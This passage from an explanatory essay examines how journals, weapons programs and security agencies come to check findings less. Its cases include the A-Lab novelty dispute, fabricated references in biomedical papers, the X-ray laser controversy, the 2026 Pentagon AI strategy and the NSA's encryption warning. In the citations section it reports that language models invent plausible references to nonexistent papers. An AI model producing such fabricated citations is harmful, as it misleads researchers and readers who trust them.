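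Chemists at Princeton and University College London then checked the results by hand in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They examined 43 compounds, including two more that the A-Lab had made with human help, and concluded that none was new. The software had misidentified most of them, and other chemists had already reported the rest.

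Leeman and colleagues think about two-thirds of the claimed successes were known compounds that the A-Lab had mistaken for new ones because of disorder. In an ordered crystal, each element has its own positions. In a disordered one, two elements share the same positions at random, as sodium and potassium do when table salt and potassium chloride form a mixed crystal. The mistake could arise in this way:

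1. The Materials Project contains no disordered compounds. If chemists already knew a compound only in disordered form, a computer could propose an ordered version of it as new.
2. The robots mixed the right elements and probably made the familiar disordered compound.
3. If the two elements have similar numbers of electrons, X-rays may hardly distinguish the ordered version from the disordered one.
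4. The ordered model has more adjustable parameters, so software can often fit it to the pattern even when the simpler, disordered model is right.

A good match therefore proved little. Leeman and colleagues argue that chemists who think they have made a new compound should first try to explain the pattern with known ones, including leftover ingredients and simpler compounds of the same elements, and claim a new material only if those explanations fail. The A-Lab counted a compound as new if it was missing from a catalogue. Relying on a catalogue also led OpenAI to announce "solutions" to Erdős problems that others had already solved.

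### What the correction settled

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later published *Author Correction* in response to the concerns about identification and novelty. According to Briefly's summary of the notice, "new" now means new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. A manual re-analysis, which reviewers checked after publication, confirmed the platform's conclusions for 36 of 40 reported successes and left four uncertain.

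The correction withdraws the claim that made the paper famous, but it defends the A-Lab's identifications, most of which Leeman and colleagues had rejected. Both analyses rest on expert judgment about which structure best explains an X-ray pattern, and experts can disagree. For the question of who relaxes checking, the dispute matters less than the fact that both sides needed people to reread the patterns by hand to resolve it.

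The A-Lab had handed the check to software without openly deciding to check less, and Leeman and colleagues concluded that automated analysis of this kind was not yet reliable. The claim of novelty also passed *Nature*'s review. Outside chemists published their objections quickly, just over three months after the paper appeared, but a paper in *Nature* with a startling claim attracts far more scrutiny than an ordinary one, and the chemists had only 43 compounds to examine.

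The problem has outlasted the A-Lab dispute. Juelsholt warned in a November 2025 seminar abstract, *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, that prediction tools still often present known disordered compounds as new ordered ones. His example was Microsoft's AI system MatterGen, which had proposed an ordered compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen that turned out to be disordered when chemists made it.

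### References to papers that do not exist

Most papers never receive the attention that the A-Lab's did. To find out how often obvious errors get through, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta searched about 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026 for references to publications that do not exist. They reported the results in *Fabricated citations* (2026), a letter to *The Lancet*. Software looked up the papers' references in four databases, and according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the team used AI to separate invented references from differences in formatting.

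In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one invented reference. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in January and February 2026, about ten times the 2023 rate. The team found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. In one paper, 18 of the 30 references were invented, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers*.

CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reported that the detection method had a precision of 91%, so roughly one flagged reference in eleven was probably a false alarm. False alarms at that rate could not produce a tenfold rise. AI is the most likely cause, since language models readily produce plausible references to papers that don't exist. Topaz and colleagues also mention deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers),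 and the audit cannot show how much each cause contributed.

Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the 2,810 flagged papers remained uncorrected, which means journals had acted on only about 45. Some of the papers were only a few months old, and corrections take time, but a journal can look up a reference in minutes, mostly with software. Comparing a paper with its code takes far longer, and most of the AI-written papers in the Carnegie Mellon benchmark failed that check.

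An invented reference does not make a paper's main finding wrong, and the audit detected none in more than 99.6% of papers, even in early 2026. The rise also doesn't prove that reviewers had become less careful. Many probably never looked up every reference, because an author who had typed one out had normally seen the paper. If so, authors became less careful first, by trusting a list they had not compiled, while reviewers checked as they always had.

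### More papers for about the same number of reviews

*The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) collects publishers' figures on submissions. Elsevier received more than 4.2 million in 2025, about 20% more than the year before, and Springer Nature received 3.1 million, an increase of over 30%. For much of the twentieth century, the number of published papers grew by only 4% to 6% a year.

AI probably accounts for part of the growth. Kusumegi and colleagues, whom Achim cites, estimate that scientists who adopted language models produced 24% to 89% more manuscripts, depending on their field and circumstances.

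Reviewers have not kept up. According to data from a major submission system, journals more than doubled their invitations to review over eight years, but the share that scientists accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. Doubling the invitations while the acceptance rate halves yields about the same number of reviews. This reluctance began before generative AI. At six ecology and evolution journals, the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015.

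In the simplest estimate, reviewers have a fixed amount of time, so if the number of papers grows by a factor of k, each paper gets 1/k of the checking it had before. At 20% growth a year, the number of papers roughly doubles in four years, and a paper that would have received ten hours of review gets about five.

This calculation makes two assumptions that could skew it in opposite directions. The first is that editors spread reviewers' time evenly across papers. If editors could recognise the best half and reject the rest unread, each remaining paper would still get ten hours and science would lose little. The second is that reviewers keep giving as much time however poor the papers become. Achim's model drops both assumptions.

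### Why cheaper papers can leave less verified knowledge

In Achim's model, researchers know how good their work is, but the editor does not. The editor sees only a paper's scope, meaning how ambitious and extensive it is, and uses that to decide how deeply reviewers should examine the paper. Researchers want deep review because it turns a private claim into established knowledge. Broader papers take longer to review at any given depth.

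While research is expensive, an editor can infer something about a paper's quality from its scope. A weak researcher could imitate a strong one by submitting an equally ambitious paper, but the work would cost more than the deeper review it would receive is worth to them. This deterrent disappears when research becomes cheap to produce.

Suppose a weak researcher would gain $10,000 from having a paper treated as a strong one, and each additional experiment costs $1,000. If the editor reserves deep review for papers with more than ten experiments, a weak researcher would lose money by imitating a strong one. If AI cuts the cost of an experiment to $100, the editor has to require more than a hundred. Reviewers must then check all of them, most of which are required only to discourage imitators.

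Achim proves that this cannot continue indefinitely. As production costs fall, keeping a fixed gap between the treatment of strong and weak papers eventually takes more reviewer time than any finite supply. The editor then has to narrow the gap and may end up treating all papers alike, giving weak ones more scrutiny than their value justifies and strong ones less.

Achim assumes that reviewers volunteer more time when an hour of reviewing adds more to knowledge. This fits a survey that found a paper's expected contribution to be among the main reasons for agreeing to review. As editors send out more weak papers, each hour of reviewing produces less verified knowledge, so reviewers volunteer fewer hours, which reduces the total further.

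Past some threshold, verified knowledge therefore stops growing and may fall, even though the editor makes the best possible use of the available information. If the reviewers in the earlier example lost a fifth of their time, each paper would get about four hours instead of five, and more of those hours would go to papers that did not deserve them. Achim's comparison case shows that the damage occurs because editors can't see how good each paper is. If they could, making research easier to produce would never reduce the amount of verified knowledge.

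The model's threshold is not based on data, so the model does not predict when journals will decline. There is some evidence for the imitation step. Kusumegi and colleagues found that more sophisticated writing was associated with a better chance of publication for manuscripts written without a language model, but a worse chance for those written with one. This finding concerns writing style rather than scope, although both used to take effort.

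The evidence that scientists are withdrawing from reviewing is weaker. They accept a smaller share of invitations but receive more of them, so the total number of reviews seems to have stayed about level. So far the figures fit the 1/k arithmetic at least as well as Achim's more pessimistic account. The editor in his account also ignores who wrote a paper. Real editors often know, and many would probably rely more on reputation if they received far more plausible manuscripts. This would save reviewers' time but hurt good researchers who aren't well known.

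### What could relieve the reviewers

Achim's analysis supports several remedies. Editors would depend less on scope if they had a better preliminary test of quality. Tools that let reviewers establish the same result in less time would also help, and they should attract more reviewers because each hour of reviewing would achieve more. Achim also considers submission fees that rise with a paper's scope. In his example with one strong and one weak type of researcher, such fees can restore the outcome an all-knowing editor would choose, provided papers are easy enough to produce. In practice, the fees would also deter good researchers who have little money.

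AI could supply the tools, depending on what it does for reviewers. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) gives the example of a paper that claims a 0.5% improvement on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. An AI system can write a convincing review that praises the claim's novelty, or it can rerun the experiment with different random starting points to see whether the improvement holds up. Few human reviewers have time to rerun experiments. The review gives editors more to read without testing the claim, but an editor who counts finished reviews could mistake it for a solution.

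Scientists could also check more before they submit. In a survey that Achim cites, 46% of respondents who said AI saved them time spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. This helps, but more than half spent a quarter or less.

Another approach is to weaken the reason for racing. In Hill and Stein's model, scientists take longer and do better work when the second team to finish receives nearly as much credit as the first. The mathematicians who met at Harvard in October 2026 similarly urged their colleagues to stop prizing the first proof above all else. Universities could change how they assign credit in hiring and promotion without waiting for journals. But a university that did so alone would put its scientists at a disadvantage when they applied for jobs or grants elsewhere.

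### By decision or by overload

Universities are likely to relax verification mainly because they are overloaded. Hill and Stein's survey shows that individual scientists also make deliberate choices, but most of these are small. A laboratory might skip one replication because it fears a rival. A formal decision to accept unchecked AI findings would be much harder to reach, because scientists would have to defend it to colleagues whose opinion they depend on, and each university would gain little from going first.

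If submissions keep growing faster than reviews, the average paper will receive less scrutiny each year, even if nobody decides to check less and every reviewer is as conscientious as before. The q in the rule for skipping a check falls, while people who use the papers still assume its old value. A drug company that picks a target from a published paper would then have to do more of its own checking, and might not know it.

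Journals can still limit the damage. They could search every reference list automatically, which would have caught most of the invented references that Topaz and colleagues found. They could also refuse some kinds of paper, as arXiv's computer science section did with survey articles that had not passed peer review. These measures catch the errors that are easiest to detect. They would not have caught the A-Lab's mistake, which took chemists who knew the older compounds to spot.

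Journals may therefore be among the first institutions to publish AI-generated findings after less checking than before, without intending to. Critics would also find this harder to resist than a company's announcement. Mathematicians could call for a boycott of OpenAI because one company had released 722 manuscripts on a single day, but if thousands of journals each checked a little less, no single journal would stand out for lowering its standards.

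## Military programs: the X-ray laser and current US policy

Journals check less when they have too many papers to review. The people running a military program may choose to check less because they fear an enemy will get a weapon first. They can also classify the results, so that only people with a security clearance can look for mistakes.

Secrecy lowers q, the chance that a check catches an error. Suppose a finding is wrong and any competent reader has a 10% chance of noticing. If five cleared scientists read it, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If the finding isn't secret and fifty scientists read it, the chance is 99.5%. Five people in the same laboratory probably share some assumptions, which would make their real chance lower than 41%.

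Officials have less reason to wait for a weak check. Suppose a finding has a 30% chance of being wrong, relying on a wrong finding would cost $1 billion, and a check costs $200 million in money and delay. A check by fifty readers would save the program an expected $298 million, so the program should wait for it, but a check by five readers would save only $123 million, so the program should skip it. Secrecy can therefore lead to less checking even when officials reason carefully and estimate the cost of delay honestly.

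The X-ray laser was an American weapons project of the 1980s that combined secrecy with fear of a rival. It did not involve AI, but it shows how a secret program can treat an unverified result that its sponsors want.

### What Teller told the White House

The X-ray laser was supposed to use a nuclear explosion to power intense beams of X-rays that would destroy distant missiles. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California worked on it for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles. Its most famous advocate was Edward Teller, a founder of the laboratory and the "father of the H-bomb". Roy Woodruff, the associate director in charge of the program, thought Teller and his protégé Lowell Wood were overselling it.

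In 1987 a congressman asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to investigate Woodruff's allegations. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) compared the statements he disputed with what Livermore's managers, including Woodruff, had told the government.

| Disputed statement | Woodruff's objection | What GAO found about Livermore's managers |
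|---|---|---|
| Teller to the president's science adviser, December 1983: three test measurements were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions | The agreement was only qualitative | Three weeks later, Woodruff described two of the three as "in excellent quantitative agreement" |
| Same letter: the laser was ready for engineering | It still needed critical physics experiments | Woodruff told officials that more data were needed to judge whether a weapon was feasible |
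| Teller to the chief arms negotiator, December 1984: Livermore could reach its original brightness goal in the foreseeable future | Not this century without more money | A plan of May 1984 gave a similar date, assuming more support |
| Same letter: one laser the size of a desk could shoot down all Soviet land-based missiles | "Not impossible, but very unlikely" | The director told Congress in 1986 that no data supported this |
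| Wood to the head of the CIA, April 1985: tests had reached certain levels of energy and efficiency | They had not | The program's leader had believed the same, based on faulty results |

The desk-sized laser belonged to a concept called Super-Excalibur. When Teller wrote about it, it was mainly a theoretical calculation, and Livermore had not tried it in a nuclear test. Teller qualified his claims, telling the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, that success "in principle" would take "considerable luck".

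### Objections that stayed inside the laboratory

Woodruff drafted letters to correct what Teller had told the science adviser, George Keyworth, and the arms negotiator, Paul Nitze. He sent neither because Livermore's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that he didn't. Batzel told GAO that Keyworth was a physicist who knew Teller as a "technical optimist" and would not misread him. Batzel objected to the letter to Nitze because it asked for specific funding outside the normal budget process.

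Woodruff did speak to both men. He spent about two hours with Nitze in February 1985 but left nothing in writing. He had no chance to put his case to McFarlane or to William Casey, the head of the CIA.

Livermore's director did not want a written correction, and that was enough to stop one. In an open field, Woodruff could have published a reply, and other physicists could have compared the two sets of claims.

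Woodruff resigned from his post in October 1985. He said he had been forced out and reduced to entry-level status after making his allegations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Probes Report That Teller Gave Misleading 'Star Wars' Data*. Other scientists with doubts would have noticed how he was treated, although the University of California, which ran Livermore, later agreed to give him a suitable job.

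### The error in the test results

Apart from the argument over optimism, some of the measurements were wrong. Livermore tested the laser in underground nuclear explosions and had to measure its beam in the instant before the blast destroyed the equipment. According to the Department of Energy, which owned the laboratory, the pulse was so intense that it interacted with the measuring device. The figures for the laser's total power were unreliable, though nobody disputed that the tests had produced X-ray laser light.

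The faulty results reached senior officials before Livermore corrected them. Wood used them in his CIA briefing on 23 April 1985. Livermore presented results to the managers of the missile-shield program in June, then had to hold another briefing in July to revise some of them. Teller was due to meet Reagan on 11 June, before the correction. Keyworth (1985), in *Dr. Edward Teller's Visit With the President*, told the White House chief of staff to expect Teller to talk about the bomb-powered laser. Keyworth wrote the memo before the meeting, so it cannot show whether Teller used the faulty results.

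It is less clear who found the error. A November 1985 newspaper report said that scientists at Los Alamos, Livermore and JASON, a group that advises the government, had all identified serious technical problems, and it dated the earliest critique to August 1984. GAO's *SDI Program* (1986) credits Livermore scientists with the analysis that raised doubts about the data, but this does not rule out an earlier warning from Los Alamos.

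If the August 1984 critique concerned the same error, Livermore took about eleven months to correct what it was telling the government. The error could be older, since GAO found inaccurate power calculations in "past tests" without saying when they began. A new analysis and changes to some instruments resolved most of the uncertainty.

The correction did not reduce official support. In the 1986 budget year, the Pentagon was giving Livermore $20 million for the X-ray laser, and it proposed moving another $62 million to the weapons laboratories, mostly for Livermore's research. The Department of Energy argued that the United States could assess Soviet work on such weapons only by doing the research itself, which made ignorance of Soviet progress a reason to hurry.

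### How far the audits settle the dispute

GAO concluded in 1988 that Livermore's managers had made statements similar to most of those Woodruff criticized. This weakens the popular view that Teller alone exaggerated. But the auditors used the managers' statements as their standard without checking them, and did not decide whether either side was right. Wood and the managers agreed on the laser's energy because they had relied on the same faulty tests.

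The congressman Pete Stark asked for a retraction of the report, and the agency refused, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989).

Outsiders could not check the auditors' reasoning either. In its 1986 report, GAO agreed with the Department of Energy that the instruments had no "design flaw" as such, but wrote that it could not explain why in an unclassified document. GAO also saw no reason why the latest nuclear test should have been delayed. All the critics it interviewed had taken part in the program or peer-reviewed it. Most supported the research, though they had raised problems that still needed attention.

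The Department of Energy had meanwhile commissioned two inquiries of its own. One investigator was president of Sandia, another weapons laboratory, and the other was a former director of Livermore. They found that Teller and Wood had been optimistic, but the officials who had heard the claims said they had not been misled.

Some officials doubted Teller despite the secrecy. Soon after Reagan announced the missile shield in 1983, the Pentagon's head of new weapons technology, Richard DeLauer, told the Los Angeles Times (1988) that there had been no breakthroughs on the X-ray laser. But secrecy kept independent physicists from examining the evidence and made Woodruff's corrections easier to suppress.

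The government responded to the laser's promise by funding more research, not by building a weapon. Favourable progress reports helped Livermore win that money (Los Angeles Times, 1987). In mid-1988 George Miller, Woodruff's successor, still thought the laser was not ready for engineering, although Teller had told the White House more than four years earlier that it was.

### The Pentagon's AI strategy of 2026

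Fear of losing a race now explicitly drives US policy for military AI. In a memorandum dated 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Hegseth did not define alignment, which usually means how reliably an AI system does what people intend.

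Hegseth ordered officials to get the newest AI models to the armed forces within 30 days of their public release. He said the department must remove "blockers" in areas including test and evaluation, contracting, hiring and data sharing. A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law. In a speech that month, he said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

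The memorandum also calls for constant experiments in the field, with feedback from users "within days not years". This feedback is a form of checking, and it may catch a clumsy or unreliable tool sooner than a formal test would. It is less likely to catch rare failures or wrong answers that look right to the user.

In the rule for skipping a check, Hegseth asserts that delay does more harm than errors do. The unclassified memorandum contains no estimate of either harm. In it, he calls military AI a race but names no rival and gives no evidence of a rival's progress. Other countries' militaries do sometimes move early, though. In 2020, China's military approved a Covid-19 vaccine for its troops before large trials had finished.

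### The cut to the testing office

Hegseth had already reduced the staff who check new weapons. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which is independent of the army, navy and air force, oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic conditions. His memorandum of 27 May, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support within a week. He said this would remove redundant functions and save more than $300 million a year.

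The auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office, published figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that show a partial recovery:

| Civilian positions | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
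| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Counts of the office's staff before the cut differ. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives 82 civilians and 12 military staff, while its *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives 126 authorized civilian positions. By either count, the office lost more than half its civilians. Cyber assessment has nearly recovered, but land warfare, which covers much of the equipment ground troops depend on, has about a quarter of its former positions.

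The office also oversees fewer weapons programs, down from 265 in the 2024 budget year to 173 in 2025. The staff cut does not explain the whole drop, because some programs had finished testing and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others. The remaining staff told GAO that each was covering more programs, or programs outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults. Military Times noted that the auditors had identified a risk but no confirmed case of a faulty weapon in the field.

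Secrecy made the remaining work harder. The office lost some of the secure rooms where its staff could examine classified programs. When the contractor support ended, staff also lost access to a central store of test data for about two months.

Hegseth's board cannot waive the operational tests that the law requires for major weapons. But the military can develop some weapons through a faster route, the "middle tier of acquisition", which is outside the formal mandate of the Pentagon's operational test office. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts. Its staff worried that the armed services could use this route to avoid tests without any change in the law.

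The public can also see less of what the office finds. By the end of July 2026, the office had removed its unclassified annual reports from its website, including some that had been available for years. A defense official said that adversaries could use AI to turn the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The concern is reasonable, because test reports describe how weapons fail. But removing old reports offers little protection if adversaries have already copied them, and it stops outside experts from using them to question the Pentagon's claims.

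Congress has objected to the cut, so far with little effect. The 2026 defense act requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job. Lawmakers also demanded a report on how the cut had affected testing, but the office missed the deadline. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) predicts that Jack Reed will chair the Senate's armed services committee. Reed called the cut "reckless and damaging" when Hegseth announced it.

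### Weapons that fail kill their users

Armed forces have a strong reason to test their weapons, because soldiers die when weapons don't work. Congress created the Pentagon's testing office in 1983 after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed tests, according to the Office of Senator Warren (2026). In 1986 Congress made the office responsible for live-fire testing, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley armoured vehicle.

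The services also run their own large test organizations. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) identifies the Air Force Test Center, the Army Test and Evaluation Command and the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force as the main ones. They remained after Hegseth cut the central office, but each belongs to a service that may want the weapons it tests, so they are a poor substitute for an independent office.

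Hegseth's argument also concerns soldiers' lives. He said in November 2025 that he meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". Troops may die waiting for a weapon that would have protected them, so an imperfect weapon can be better than none. The argument is most convincing during a war, when troops urgently need new equipment and soon find out whether it works.

Faster testing could reduce the need for such a choice. In December 2025 GAO recommended involving testers from the start, testing in repeated rounds, and using digital twins, which are computer models of real equipment. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. It had addressed none of them by August 2026, according to Senator Warren's office.

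Concern for soldiers' safety encourages testing more when a weapon will be used soon. A rifle that jams will probably do so in its first battle, and the soldiers who survive will complain. A missile shield, as the X-ray laser would have been, might wait decades for a real attack, and the officials who approved it could have retired by then. They would bear little of the country's loss if they were wrong.

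### Testing AI tools and accepting AI findings

The strategy memorandum mostly concerns AI tools that the military uses, such as chatbots, planning software and battlefield agents. Testing a tool is different from verifying a scientific finding it produces. A thoroughly tested AI system could still propose an explosive that turns out to be unstable, and chemists could confirm a good proposal from an untested one. The Pentagon's impatience with testing AI tools is therefore only indirect evidence that it would accept unchecked science.

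Two parts of the memorandum are more relevant to AI-generated science. Hegseth told the Department of War to use the computing platform of the Genesis Mission, a presidential program for science and technology. He also set up a project called Open Arsenal to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". If an AI system's analysis of an enemy weapon led to a new design within hours, people would have little time to check the analysis. The department does not say how much checking it would require.

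For most weapons, physical tests would catch some of the errors. If an AI system wrongly predicts that a new alloy will stop a bullet, engineers will probably find out when they shoot at a sample. The testing office gets involved later, when there is a weapon to try in realistic conditions, so its loss of staff matters most for faults that appear only at that stage.

A finding is more likely to go unchecked if officials can use it without building anything. Examples include an estimate of what an enemy's radar can detect and a prediction of how a nuclear weapon would behave. Teller's desk-sized laser also reached the chief arms negotiator as a calculation, about a device nobody had tested. The National Security Agency's encryption warning is a closer modern parallel than the Pentagon's AI strategy, because the warning concerns AI findings themselves.

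## US security agencies and the unpublished AI findings on encryption

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some of the encryption in use today. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and also advises on protecting the government's most sensitive networks. It told the operators of those networks to replace their older encryption faster, but it did not describe the discoveries.

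### Two statements on one day

Most encryption depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any useful time. RSA, which protects much online banking, would fail if someone found a fast way to recover two large prime numbers from their product. A large enough quantum computer could do this, so in 2024 the US standards institute, NIST, published "post-quantum" methods designed to resist such machines.

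The NSA said in its own statement that the AI discoveries, alongside concerns about quantum computing, presented "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. On the same day, it signed a calmer statement with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The three agencies said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" and that they reached this assessment "in consultation with these technology companies", as quoted in TechRadar's *'We're not doomed'*.

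ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* presented the two statements as a disagreement. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that the agencies were "answering different questions". The joint statement concerned attacks that are possible now. The NSA was also worried about adversaries who record encrypted messages today and plan to decrypt them later.

Suppose a ministry finishes replacing its encryption in 2031, and its messages must stay secret for ten years. If an attack becomes practical in 2038, it will expose secrets in any recorded messages the ministry sent between 2028 and 2031. Finishing in 2028 would avoid nearly all of that loss, so the ministry can have good reason to hurry even if nobody can read its messages this year.

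The NSA also published technical guidance telling operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies. Matishak and Martin (2026) noted in *Feds* that the agency did not claim anyone had broken these methods, and that it had not approved any of them for national security systems. The NSA also suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that operators cannot yet upgrade, which it would be unlikely to do if it thought someone had found a fast way to break RSA at any size.

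Eight companies backed the government that evening: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Their statement strongly supported moving to NIST's standards "as soon as possible" but gave no evidence about the discoveries behind the warning. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, wrote in a separate post, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." He added that the company could not yet give all the details, according to Associated Press' *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026).

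### What outsiders can check

Two days before the warning, Anthropic had published four papers on a different kind of encryption, and many people assumed the NSA was warning about those. A US official said the NSA was warning about a different discovery, Hindustan Times reported. The public knows far less about that discovery than about the papers.

| | Discoveries behind the NSA's warning | Anthropic's published papers |
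|---|---|---|
| Encryption affected | "Some" of what is in use, not named | Some of the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards |
| Who made the discovery | US AI companies, which the agencies did not name | Anthropic, with unreleased Claude models |
| Who assessed it | The agencies, with the companies | 21 outside cryptographers, among others |
| Danger today | Not "immediate and widespread" | None at the key sizes in use |
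| Can anyone else check it? | No | Yes, all four papers are public |

Faisal (2026) writes in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the Financial Times attributed the unpublished discoveries to OpenAI and Anthropic. If that is right, two of the eight companies that endorsed the government's advice also made the discoveries that prompted it.

The best evidence that the discoveries are real comes from Britain. CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reported that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called the discovery new and "valid" and said it related to algorithms in use, but would not give specifics. His remark suggests that someone outside the companies had checked the work, though it doesn't show who or how thoroughly.

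An AI company with a practical attack on RSA could prove it without revealing the method by publishing the two prime factors of a well-known test number, which anyone could multiply to check. In September an Anthropic engineer, Steve Weis, used Claude to help break an 896-bit RSA challenge. The Business Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* reports that the work took about ten days and thousands of powerful chips, and did not produce a faster way to break modern encryption.

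No company is known to have done the same for the 2,048-bit numbers that banks use. This is weak evidence that no one has found a better attack, because a discovery might cut the time for an attack from a trillion years to a million, which would alarm cryptographers but still be too slow to demonstrate. Experts would have to read the argument to check it, and so far only people the companies or the agencies have briefed can do that.

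### What the outside cryptographers found

Rumours about Anthropic's papers began before publication. On 29 November an Anthropic employee drew attention to a new body called the Cryptography Incident Review Group. Elon Musk then said he had heard from several people that an AI company had broken RSA. The next day Anthropic published the four papers, none of which affected RSA.

The most important paper describes an attack on lattice cryptography, which hides information in grids of points with hundreds of dimensions. NIST's standards ML-KEM, which sets up shared keys, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures, use "structured" lattices, whose regular algebraic pattern makes the encryption faster but could help an attacker. Anthropic's attack exploits this kind of structure and needs a quantum computer.

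For a large enough lattice, the attack is far quicker than earlier methods. At the sizes in use, it is far slower. An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose the old attack takes 2ⁿ steps, where n measures the size of a structured block, and the new one takes 2 to the power of 9 × (log₂ n)²:

| Block size n | Steps in the old attack | Steps in the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁵⁶ | 2⁵⁷⁶ |
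| 1,024 | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 2⁹⁰⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2¹²⁹⁶ |

The new attack wins easily at n = 4,096 but loses badly at n = 256. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026) explains that both NIST standards keep n at 256 and raise security by using more blocks. Strengthening them in the usual way therefore does not bring them into the range where the new attack wins. The real attack is even less practical than the invented one. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, a member of the review group, said in ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall well short of breaking even the weakest versions of the two standards.

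The group recommended that organisations continue to adopt the new standards. "At present, the reported attack falls far short of compromising the current NIST standards," it wrote, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*. It added that a quantum computer could break the older methods with far fewer resources. But it expected someone to improve the attack soon and did not know whether improvements would ever threaten the NIST standards.

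This was a quick first assessment. Anthropic had shown its results to several members on 16 November, two weeks before publication. Some of the reviewers also had a stake in the outcome, since IBM developed the algorithms behind both standards and would be embarrassed if they failed. But Anthropic, which had more to gain from a dramatic result, reached the same conclusion about present-day systems. If the reviewers missed something, other cryptographers can now find it.

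No one can yet test the attack by running it. Keegan Ryan, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, said such findings are hard to verify because the computers they require don't exist yet, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. Cryptographers can still check the proof and count the operations, which was enough to judge the danger to ML-KEM.

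The review group also mentioned recent AI-generated attacks on structured lattices. The attacks work on ordinary computers and are slightly faster than cryptographers had expected. They appeared within about five weeks of OpenAI's October disproof, also AI-generated, of a hypothesis about the speed of algorithms. The attacks build on that disproof, so a mistake in it could undermine them too.

### Whether the agencies relaxed verification

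The agencies say they assessed the discoveries, and the NSA employs its own cryptographers. If that account is accurate, they did not rely only on the companies' word. Intelligence agencies rarely publish the evidence for their advice, and no public evidence shows that these agencies checked the findings less than they would have checked a warning from a human mathematician.

The checking moved to a closed group, in which the companies helped judge the importance of their own discoveries. It made sense to consult them because they understood the work best, but they also had a stake in the answer. Metz reports in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that Anthropic's share price rose 15% amid rumours that it had broken a major code. An AI company might also want to play down a discovery for fear that regulators would restrict its models.

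As in weapons research, fewer readers are less likely to catch a mistake. Secrecy is much better justified here than it was for many claims about the X-ray laser, because publishing a real attack could help criminals before organisations had replaced the weak encryption. A larger closed group of readers would be a reasonable compromise. Such a review is possible, since 21 cryptographers assessed work of this kind for Anthropic before its release, although rumours about it spread before then.

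Congress could provide another check by asking who had checked the mathematics, though its members could not do so themselves. Hours before Anthropic released its papers, Representatives James Walkinshaw and Bennie Thompson asked for a classified briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI and several agencies, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

### Why a warning needs less proof than a promise

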